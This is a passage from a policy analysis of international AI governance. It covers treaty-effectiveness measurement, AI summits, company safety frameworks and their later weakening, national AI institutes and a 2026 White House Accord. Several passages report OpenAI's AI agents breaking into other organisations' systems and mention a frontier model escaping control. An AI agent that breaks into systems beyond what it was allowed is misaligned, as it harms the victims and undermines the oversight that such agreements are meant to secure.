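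Governments could connect the two groups without merging them. A country that belongs to WAICO could ask one of the institutes to test a model it wants to buy, and the institutes could publish their methods so that Chinese laboratories can repeat the tests. Common methods would be some progress even if neither side sent inspectors to the other.

### Reasons not to build it

The American government objects to global AI governance altogether. Even if it changed its mind, inspections would pose a security risk, because inspectors would work close to some of the most valuable secrets in the world. A spy who copied a model's weights would gain far more than one who learned how much uranium a plant holds. Verification devices that reveal only whether a rule was broken might reduce this risk, but engineers still have to build and test them.

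An effective inspectorate could also become too powerful. The measures that Koopmanschap and Barten found in the eight proposals include switches that disable chips remotely, licences for developers, official approval before training and monitoring of where researchers work. Whoever controls a system that can stop a dangerous training run could also use it to shut down a political opponent's computers or protect large companies from new competitors. Governments could require several countries to approve any shutdown, which would make abuse less likely but slow the response in an emergency.

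Inspections can also give false reassurance. Iraq passed its inspections before 1991, and some governments relied on the results. If an AI inspectorate approved a developer's declared sites while a hidden one kept running, other governments might be less alert than if there were no inspectorate. Even an accurate report may not lead to a peaceful response. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and within weeks Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. Israel had other reasons to attack, so the report may not have caused the attack, but it did not prevent it.

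Negotiators could also spend years defining "frontier model" while developers moved to smaller models or different chips. Critics such as Matthias Spielkamp would rather use those years to enforce existing laws. National regulators can handle much of the oversight of companies in their own territory, and an international body that duplicated them would mostly add paperwork. But a foreign government has no reason to accept an American regulator's word that an American laboratory is safe, and outside checks are meant to provide that assurance.

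Most of these objections concern inspectors and apply much less to a small office that receives incident reports and calls governments together. Such an office would need staff on duty day and night, a contact in each capital and an agreed trigger. It could not steal a model's weights or switch off a data centre. Governments could set it up with or without the United States and China, while engineers were still working on the chips.

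## What makes an international agreement effective, and how to measure it

Researchers look for the results of an agreement at three levels. Output is what governments produce, such as a text, a committee or a list of phone numbers. Outcome is a change in what people do, and impact is a change in the danger. Researchers separate these levels because an office that collects AI incident reports could be staffed every night and still make no difference if companies kept reporting as late as before.

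| Agreement | Output | Outcome | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | A treaty, later amendments and a fund for poorer countries | Factories stop making the harmful chemicals | The ozone layer recovers |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | A treaty and yearly reports | Armies destroy their mines | Mines kill and injure fewer people |
| An invented agreement on AI incidents | A text and a contact in each capital | Companies warn victims sooner | Fewer break-ins spread or start a crisis |

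In *Effectiveness*, a reference entry on environmental policy, Sprinz considers impact the best level to measure. Outcomes, or changes in conduct, are second best, provided that the conduct causes the danger. Output is the easiest to count, and governments like to announce it.

Compliance is the degree to which conduct matches a promise, while effectiveness is the change that the agreement brings about. Suppose two governments each take 84 days to pass on a warning. One promises to do it within 90 days and complies fully without changing anything. The other promises to do it within 3 days and cuts the time to 20. It never complies, but its warnings arrive about nine weeks earlier than before.

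### Promises that are easy to keep

In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, among others, observed that states mostly keep their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They blamed most violations on unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or events beyond a government's control. They therefore recommended technical help, better ways to settle disputes and more openness, and saw little use for sanctions.

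Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied with an analogy to school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has done any harm. She counts wrong notes at concerts in her own district and in one that still pays for rehearsals, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so high compliance may only mean that they chose treaties that were easy to keep.

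Downs and his co-authors want to know how deep an agreement is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model of a trade treaty, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each gains by cheating while the other complies. A 5% cut holds if a country that cheats then faces two periods of high tariffs. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%. Deeper agreements need stronger penalties, so if governments can't or won't punish each other, they will mostly make shallow promises and keep them.

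Arms control provides some support for this argument. Downs and colleagues calculate that the 1979 SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union let both sides increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%, so complying required little sacrifice. Trade rules became stricter in the 1990s, and governments made retaliation easier at the same time. The 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles is harder to fit into the argument, because it was deep and had no built-in penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was nearing its end, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty. This answer is somewhat unconvincing, because the Soviet Union lasted another four years.

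Other scholars accept that governments choose treaties they can live with but argue that the treaties can still be useful. In 2005 Jana von Stein argued that the countries which promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments were largely those already inclined to keep such a promise. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), that a treaty can attract willing governments and still constrain them later, when complying becomes inconvenient. They also criticised von Stein's statistics and found that the selection of willing governments explained little of the gap between her results and Simmons's earlier ones.

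The debate matters for AI because a shallow promise, like the one on outside evaluation in the Paris Call, can produce an excellent compliance record. Shallow agreements can still be useful because governments can deepen them later, but we can't tell from compliance alone whether they have.

### The Montreal Protocol on a scale from 0 to 1

Researchers in Oslo and Potsdam developed a formula that takes account of what would have happened anyway:

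effectiveness = (actual result − result without the agreement) / (best attainable result − result without the agreement)

A score of 0 means that the agreement changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it achieved everything possible. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003) explain in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* that the score makes very different agreements comparable. Of the three numbers used to calculate it, usually only the actual result can be observed.

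The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a successful agreement. Its members have phased out 98% of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental news site Earth.Org. If the starting level is 100, the actual result is 2 and the best attainable result is 0. The score then depends on how much of these chemicals factories would have produced without the treaty.

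| Assumed production without the treaty | Level | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 3% a year for twenty years | 181 | 0.99 |
| Stays the same | 100 | 0.98 |
| Falls by half anyway | 50 | 0.96 |
| Falls by 90% anyway | 10 | 0.80 |
| Falls by 98% anyway | 2 | 0 |

The first row uses the growth rate from a 2009 simulation of a world without the protocol by Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA, in which two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The lower rows reflect a doubt raised by Downs and colleagues, who point out that most of the early cuts came before ratification. They also cite the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded in 1994 that the protocol formalized cuts that polluters were already willing to make.

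This may well be true of the first few years. The 1987 text required rich countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century, and some were already doing so. The claim is much less plausible for the complete phase-out that followed, which also covered poorer countries, with an international fund helping to pay their costs. Members also had to stop trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out, a penalty of the kind Downs recommends.

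The table also shows a weakness in the formula. Between the first row and the third, the treaty's contribution falls from 179 units to 48, but the score barely changes because the problem is almost solved in both cases. Some researchers therefore use separate measures for how much difference the agreement made and how close the world came to the best solution.

An agreement's apparent impact also depends on when it is measured. Sprinz notes that the ozone layer will not return to its 1980s level before the 2060s. Someone measuring impact in 1995 would have seen a damaged ozone layer and might have called the Montreal Protocol a failure, although factories were already ending production of ozone-depleting chemicals. *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness* recommends measuring over the whole time an agreement is in operation and including the period before it. That would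 credit the protocol with cuts that governments or companies made early because they expected a treaty.

### An invented agreement on AI incidents

Suppose governments agree that AI companies must warn a foreign victim quickly when their agents break in. As the result without an agreement, take the 84 days between the Medicare intrusion and OpenAI's email to the Australian authorities. The best attainable result might be 3 days, which is also how long EU data protection law gives a company to tell the regulator about a breach after discovering it. If the average delay under the agreement is 20 days, then

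(20 − 84) / (3 − 84) = (−64) / (−81) = 0.79

The agreement has achieved 79% of the possible improvement. This score depends on a baseline of 84 days, which comes from a single case that reached the newspapers partly because the delay was so long. OpenAI informed more than 100 other organisations of incidents, and if most of those warnings were faster, 84 days overstates the usual delay. The company has also been through a parliamentary inquiry since, so it would probably report sooner now even without an agreement. The same 20 days give very different scores with other baselines.

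| Average delay without the agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| 84 days | 0.79 |
| 40 days | 0.54 |
| 25 days | 0.23 |
| 15 days | −0.42 |

In the last row, companies would have been faster without the agreement, perhaps because they now wait for a ministry to approve each message.

It also matters when the duty begins. OpenAI took 55 of the 84 days to get the breach on record. A duty that begins at discovery could shorten only the remaining 29 days, and it would give companies a reason not to look hard for breaches. If the agreement did make them look harder, they might find break-ins that had gone unnoticed for months, and the average delay would rise even though the agreement was working.

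Oran Young, an American scholar of international environmental agreements, has criticised the formula on similar grounds. He argues that nobody can reliably estimate what would have happened without an agreement, because technology, the economy and scientific knowledge also change. People also disagree about what is "best". Three days may be best for a hospital whose records are leaking, while a company might need ten to find out what its agents did. Young adds that the formula ignores side effects. An AI agreement could score 0.79 while swamping a small country's only security team with trivial reports.

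Hovi and colleagues concede much of this but quote the philosopher Jon Elster's remark that "you can't beat something with nothing". They say that estimates that are wrong in absolute terms can still show whether one agreement did better than another, or whether a new rule helped, as long as the errors are about the same in both cases. Young (2003), *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, praises the concept but replies that the revised version has still not solved the problems with the two estimated numbers. For AI, comparing one year with the next is probably the safer use of such estimates, though even that fails if companies change how they define an incident.

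### What 224 studies found

The broadest statistical evidence on treaties comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects with numbers. Only about 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, reported enough detail for their results to be combined, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

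In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. Across these five fields, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results, but procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not.

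Smaller negotiations also seemed to do better. Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries, and he and Hoffman suspect that large forums weaken a text until everyone can accept it. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* listed several of these comparisons in advance, so the researchers can't have chosen those afterwards for their striking results.

The results count against an AI agreement that relies on openness alone, but they are not conclusive. A real effect can fail to reach statistical significance, especially when there are few studies. The researchers also converted every result into a Z-value, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A high Z-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it is a poor measure of how large the effect was. Economists have yearly trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries, so even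 a modest gain in trade can produce a high Z-value, while a treaty that prevented one war might have no detectable effect in the data.

The synthesis covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it excludes the hotline, the agreement on incidents at sea and all the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which are the closest models for an AI channel with Beijing. The 53 treaties it covers are also a small, untypical sample of the more than 250,000 that exist, although the Earth.Org article describes the work as an analysis of 250,000 agreements.

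Some of the results are also hard to attribute to the treaties. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it. But nearly every country joined within a few years, which left researchers with hardly any non-members for comparison. The result for enforcement has a similar weakness, because governments may accept sanctions mainly in agreements they already intend to keep.

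Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies found the largest effects around signature, much smaller ones at ratification and none when a treaty entered into force. He takes this as a sign that negotiating and signing change how governments think. Downs would more likely say that governments signed because they were already changing. If Hoffman is right, a non-binding political commitment could achieve much of what a treaty does. Sprinz, however, cites research on water quality in Europe in which legally binding agreements did better than non-binding ones.

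Even trade treaties have a more mixed record than the synthesis suggests. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* collects 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization and its predecessor. On average, the estimates show that membership increases trade, but they vary widely and some are negative. According to Poirier, trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. This is evidence against Downs's claim that deeper cooperation needs stronger penalties, since trade was his main example.

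### Scores for summit pledges

Summit pledges are usually political commitments, so studies of treaties mostly leave them out. The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, has scored them every year since 1996. Its volunteers select some pledges from each summit and give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. They convert the average into a percentage, in which 0 becomes 50%.

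van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, give the members an average of 80% for that summit, down from 92% for 2024 and 96% for 2023. The long-run average is 78%, according to *G7 France*, a volume of essays for the Évian summit. Toronto's researchers on the G20 use the same scale and have reported a long-run average of roughly 70%. Leaders like these numbers. When Germany hosted the G7 in 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz cited a rate of about 80% as evidence of what the meetings achieve, in a remark that opens the report by Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*.

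The score gives credit for partial work, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that leaders kept four promises out of five. A group in which every member did half the job on every pledge would get 50%. The 2025 score covers 20 of the 148 pledges made at Kananaskis, Canada. In one of them, the leaders "reiterate our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East". Six of the eight members (the EU counts as one) got full marks for this, Japan got 0 and the United States got −1, which converts to 81%. The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, and an outsider can check whether a roadmap exists. Leaders could therefore raise a summit's average by making less demanding pledges.

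Compliance with trade pledges averaged 52% from 1975 to 2003 and 78% from 2004 to 2024, according to *G7 France*. Governments may have become more reliable, or they may have made easier promises. The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels used a stricter method in 1992. They compared the economic promises of the summits from 1975 to 1989 with what then happened to growth, inflation and other targets, and found that leaders had delivered about a third of what they promised. This method can understate compliance, because a recession can make a government miss a target it tried to meet.

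The Toronto scores are more useful for comparing members that made the same promise. For the Kananaskis summit, the EU scored 95% and Japan 65%. In an older G7 Research Group dataset that still includes Russia, average scores range from +0.24 for Russia to +0.66 for the United Kingdom. None of these figures accounts for what governments would have done without the summits, so they measure compliance but not effectiveness.

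### When success looks like nothing happening

Security agreements are harder to assess than summit pledges because they are meant to prevent events that would be rare even without them. Suppose an AI incident would start a dangerous crisis between two rivals once in ten years on average, and a working incident channel would reduce that to once in twenty. The chance of ten years without such a crisis is 37% without the channel and 61% with it. Someone who initially thought the channel had a 50% chance of working should raise that to only 62% after ten quiet years. After thirty, the figure would be 82%, but the technology and the governments would have changed greatly by then.

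Governments also hide violations. The Washington Naval Treaty, signed by the main naval powers in 1922, limited the size of warships. According to the historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Two American aircraft carriers also exceeded the treaty's limit of 33,000 tons, weighing about 36,000 tons each. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then built a huge secret programme to make them. Western governments had suspicions but learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, so a compliance score from 1985 would have been badly wrong.

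More openness can make security look worse. If an AI agreement persuades companies to report break-ins they used to keep quiet about, the number of known incidents will rise in its first years. Critics will say the agreement has failed, and nobody could prove them wrong from the totals alone. Counting the incidents that victims discover for themselves separately would help, since a reporting duty affects those less.

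### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Process tracing means following a decision step by step and looking for evidence that would exist only if the agreement had mattered. A minister's memo citing the agreement as the reason for a new reporting rule would be good evidence of its influence, while a draft of the same rule from a year earlier would be evidence against it. Dates can also help, as when Ukraine shipped out its last highly enriched uranium days before the Seoul summit. The method works even for a single case. But governments release these documents late or never, and officials who want credit for a success will remember the agreement as more important than it was.

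Comparing members with non-members requires more cases. Suppose the average delay in warning victims falls from 84 to 20 days in member countries, and from 80 to 50 days elsewhere. Members would probably have improved by about 30 days without the agreement too, so a fairer baseline for them is 54 days. The score is then (20 − 54) / (3 − 54), or 0.67 instead of 0.79. This comparison can overstate the agreement's effect, because governments that join may already have been more willing to speed up warnings. It can also understate the effect if companies adopt the faster procedure worldwide, since the agreement then shortens delays in non-member countries as well.

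Researchers can also ask experts what would have happened without an agreement. Teams studying environmental treaties have given specialists written instructions and asked them to estimate pollution in that case, then averaged the answers and compared them with an outside assessment. Hovi and colleagues suggest publishing the whole range of estimates, so that readers can see how much the score depends on a guess. For AI, it would be better to ask before an agreement takes effect, when nobody knows the result or has a success to defend.

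Interviews with insiders can reveal that an agreement has had little effect. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* covers a voluntary code on hiring health workers from abroad. Eleven months after the code's adoption, most of the officials and experts interviewed in four rich countries saw no significant policy change as a direct result of it, and most still saw none four years after adoption.

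Exercises can provide data when real emergencies are rare. Operators in Washington and Moscow test their hotline every hour, and every few years the IAEA has governments practise their response to a simulated reactor accident. An AI incident office could send every capital an unannounced test warning outside working hours and record how long each government takes to find someone who understands it. Four such tests a year in thirty countries would produce 120 measurements, far more than real crises are likely to provide. The tests would show whether a government can answer a warning, but not whether a company would admit a real break-in.

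## What AI summits and pledges have changed so far

Some promises about AI are now old enough to test with these methods. Governments have held four general AI summits since 2023, and companies have made safety pledges at or around them. Researchers have mostly scored the companies, because the governments promised little that anyone could check. The strongest argument for the summits is that they helped create national institutes that test AI models.

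### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Main promises | Who signed | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Cooperation on understanding frontier risks | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | None among the major AI powers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety frameworks from companies; risk thresholds from governments | 16 companies; 27 countries and the EU | China, from the governments' text |
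| Paris, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and the United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI and its benefits | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | None among the major AI powers |

The British government called the first summit on frontier AI models, and the summit's declaration warned that these models could cause catastrophic harm. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China agreed that governments should help test models before release.

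Companies made their strongest pledges at the Seoul summit. They promised that, before the next summit, they would publish frameworks defining intolerable risks and explaining how they would keep their models below that level. If they could not, they would not develop or deploy the model. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledges but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Governments agreed to work together on the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose severe risks, as Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* describes. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but its declaration contained no thresholds, so companies continued to set their own.

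France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. US Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, and so did Britain, though for nearly the opposite reason. The British government said the text was too vague on global governance and did not address national security enough.

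India's AI Impact Summit was mostly about access, skills and uses such as health care and farming. Companies there promised to share statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. The United States endorsed the declaration even though Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, which suggests the declaration required very little.

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while safety became a smaller part of the agenda. This was partly a reasonable correction, since a government with hardly any data centres has more immediate AI problems than a frontier model escaping control. But governments never resumed their unfinished work on thresholds at the summits, so the Call for Control was still asking for it in September 2026.

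Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", so it will cover both safety and economic benefits. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reported that the Swiss government wants to establish stable processes for international talks. This would address a weakness, because each host has so far chosen its own priorities and had no duty to report on the previous summit's promises. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

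### Who published a framework

The companies' Seoul commitment had a deadline of 10 February 2025, and outsiders could check whether the promised documents existed. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded all sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−.

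Four more companies had joined by then, for a total of twenty. By December 2025, twelve had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Mistral and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI still had none.

The Seoul promise can't account for all twelve frameworks. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit. The other nine appeared afterwards, several in the last days before the deadline. If none of those nine companies would have published without the promise, the effectiveness formula gives (12 − 3) / (20 − 3), or 0.53. If four would have published anyway, the score falls to 5/13, or 0.38. The promise very likely had some effect, because Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are unlikely to have all published in the same two weeks by chance.

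### What the frameworks promise

Publishing a framework is only useful if it commits the company to something. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the French non-profit SaferAI, compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% if the text did not mention a practice to 100% if it covered the practice in exemplary detail. One researcher first assessed each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores.

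Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so companies could have written much better frameworks without any new ideas. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have broken a promise. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, although this was central to the Seoul commitment.

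These scores don't measure compliance, because the companies never promised to meet all 65 criteria. Stelling and her co-authors also assessed only what the companies wrote, and a company can do more or less than it wrote. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. The study discloses that SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

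Anthropic's other results show how much a score depends on the standard used. Before the Bletchley summit, several companies published their safety policies at the British government's request, and researchers compared them with the government's list of good practices. Anthropic got 82% and Amazon 58%, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*. In SaferAI's study two years later, they got 34% and 18%, mainly because SaferAI's standard was much more demanding.

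### Promises that change after the summit

The Seoul commitments have no penalties, so a company can publish a framework on time and weaken it later. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of the twelve frameworks. He traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven companies and classified each as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or new. He also checked whether a reader could learn of each important change from the company's announcement or changelog.

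Of the important changes companies made to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. For example, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds was AI that substantially sped up research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. The new version compares the speed of research only with "historical rates", so nobody can calculate when a model has crossed the threshold.

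The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings make up just under half of all important changes. But a new commitment does not necessarily replace an old one. For example, a company could drop its promise to pause and add two promises to write reports, which would leave it with more commitments but fewer limits on what it can do.

Zhu also found that the companies' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of important changes. The figure falls to 30% if vague references to the right subject count. The accounts did not clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't claim that the companies were hiding anything, because people who write changelogs may just mention what they are proud of.

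The study's main weakness is that only Zhu and several versions of Anthropic's Claude did the coding. In a sample of fifty items, two other Claude models found slightly fewer weakenings than he did, but still more than three-quarters. But models from one family can make the same mistakes, and some of the texts they coded came from Anthropic itself. Zhu has published the coding sheets, so a human researcher could check them.

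An expert panel that graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their most important promise, to pause development at specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its grades are not neutral. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and DeepSeek never did, yet both failed, so signing alone is a poor guide to how a company will do.

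Companies have a fair argument for revising their frameworks, since they wrote the first versions before anyone had much experience with such models, and a bad threshold should not be permanent. Competition is a less reassuring reason. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory lowers its standards, the market rewards others for following. A summit promise was supposed to prevent this by binding all the competitors, but it could do so only if companies faced consequences for breaking it.

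### The promises to the White House in 2023

The most direct study of companies' conduct covers an older set of promises. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions taken from the original wording. Two researchers independently answered every question for all sixteen companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

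Companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did well on labelling AI-made images and sound (92%), partly because companies that make neither passed automatically. They did worst on protecting model weights from theft, for which the study gives two averages, 17% and 22.9%. Only 17% fits its other figures, since eleven companies scored zero and the rest met at most two of the three criteria.

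A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but a company may have defences against theft that it has good reasons not to describe. The scores can also give a pledge too much credit. Every company got credit for reporting what its models can do, but they would probably have done this without a promise to the president, because it is also how they advertise their models. Sharing non-public information with the government is one of the most useful of the thirty items for peace and security, but only two of the sixteen companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, got credit for it, through agreements that let the American AI institute test their models.

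### G7 pledges and the Hiroshima reports

Most of the G7's AI promises have been to produce documents. At Hiroshima in May 2023, the leaders said they would start a process on generative AI and finish its first stage that year, which they did. In 2024 they promised an action plan on AI at work, and their labour ministers adopted one within three months. The Toronto researchers who score summit pledges would be right to count such promises as kept, but that doesn't show that the documents had any effect.

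The Hiroshima process led to a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, with eleven recommended actions. The OECD turned the code into a questionnaire and opened it to companies in February 2025. Companies describe how they identify risks, test and protect their models, and report incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers on one website.

Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI. Several were Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu and NEC, which are not leading frontier developers but whose government had started the process. This is decent participation for a voluntary survey, and the common questions make companies easier to compare than twelve differently organised frameworks do. But the OECD doesn't verify the answers, and a company that has already published a safety framework can fill in much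 of the form by copying from it. A better measure of the questionnaire's effect would be how many companies report a new practice in their second answer and can document when it began.

### The institutes

The national AI institutes have outlasted the summits. They employ people who can find out what a model does, which most governments could not do in 2022.

| Institute | Start | Money |
|---|---|---|
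| United Kingdom | November 2023 | About £66 million a year |
| United States | Announced in November 2023 | $10 million in its first budget |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| France | January 2025 | No separate legal body; existing agencies share the work |
| Australia | Early 2026 | A$29.9 million |

The British institute has by far the most money in this group. Canada spends perhaps a tenth as much per year. That may pay for research and some joint tests, but not for fully examining every new frontier model.

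Judging by the dates, the summits deserve some of the credit for the British and American institutes, but not all of it. The British institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce on AI models that the government announced in April 2023, before it announced the Bletchley summit, so Britain would probably have set up something similar without the summit. The American institute is more closely connected to the summit. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in London on the summit's first day, although President Biden's executive order two days earlier had already given much of the work to its parent agency. The summit may well explain why the institute was ready to announce that week, but it can't explain why the American government wanted one.

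In Seoul, ten countries and the EU declared that they would cooperate through AI safety institutes. Canada, France and South Korea opened theirs within nine months, but Australia took until 2026. Germany and Italy signed the declaration but did not help found the institutes' network. Kenya was a founder even though it had not signed. The declaration seems to have encouraged governments that were already interested but had little effect on the others. ChatGPT would have pushed many governments towards some kind of testing body anyway. My guess is that the summits had a modest effect, leading several institutes to open a year or so earlier and making them more similar.

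Access to models also improved slowly. Politico reported in April 2024, almost six months after Bletchley, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the British institute test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute that August. By the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested a new model from each company before its release. The companies could have refused, so this is a change in their conduct, and the summits deserve some of the credit.

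There is also some evidence that testing reduces danger. In 2025 the American institute found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day. This is a small result, but it is more than most summit declarations have demonstrably achieved. However, the institutes had no right of access to OpenAI and did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

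Two of the institutes changed their names and priorities after elections. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain's Labour government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons rather than on bias or free speech. The Trump administration renamed the American institute that June and told it to test models and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The American institute later published critical evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such work can be technically sound, but it makes the institute look to Beijing more like a competitor than a neutral tester. The new priorities may even have helped work on loss of control and weapons, because both governments kept the technical staff on security work. The changes also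 show that a new government can redirect an institute without breaking any international promise.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

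- monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not break into other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

The Accord adds no regulatory requirements, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it nothing stronger than "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the Accord's terms as "police yourselves". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government will not appoint a common auditor, and the companies have not agreed on a single testing method. A company could therefore hire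 an undemanding auditor, and none of the four commitments requires it to publish the auditor's findings.

Supporters defend the Accord as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" that every major American laboratory had accepted several layers of review. The text says it may later make sense to turn these steps into law. The Accord also covers training, which the Call for Control left out, and its clause on break-ins addresses what OpenAI's agents did in July. The American government, which rejects global rules, has at least agreed with the companies on what good controls should include.

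Five of the six companies had already made voluntary promises, so the new pledge is not a first step for them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI promised the White House internal and external testing in July 2023, and Nvidia joined them that September. They meant to keep those promises until regulation replaced them. Three years later, there is no comprehensive federal law on frontier models, and the companies have signed a second voluntary text. The new pledge adds a board committee and an audit of internal controls, which go beyond the 2023 promises, and xAI is a new signatory. An easy early test would be whether each company names its auditor and the members of its board committee. If they haven't done so by the Geneva summit, the case for a law will be much stronger.

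### Four initiatives and what to check by the end of 2027

The 2026 initiatives can be judged at the same three levels: output, outcome and impact. So far they have produced mainly output, which is normal for agreements a few weeks or months old. It is too early to measure their impact, so the table lists the danger each would have to reduce.

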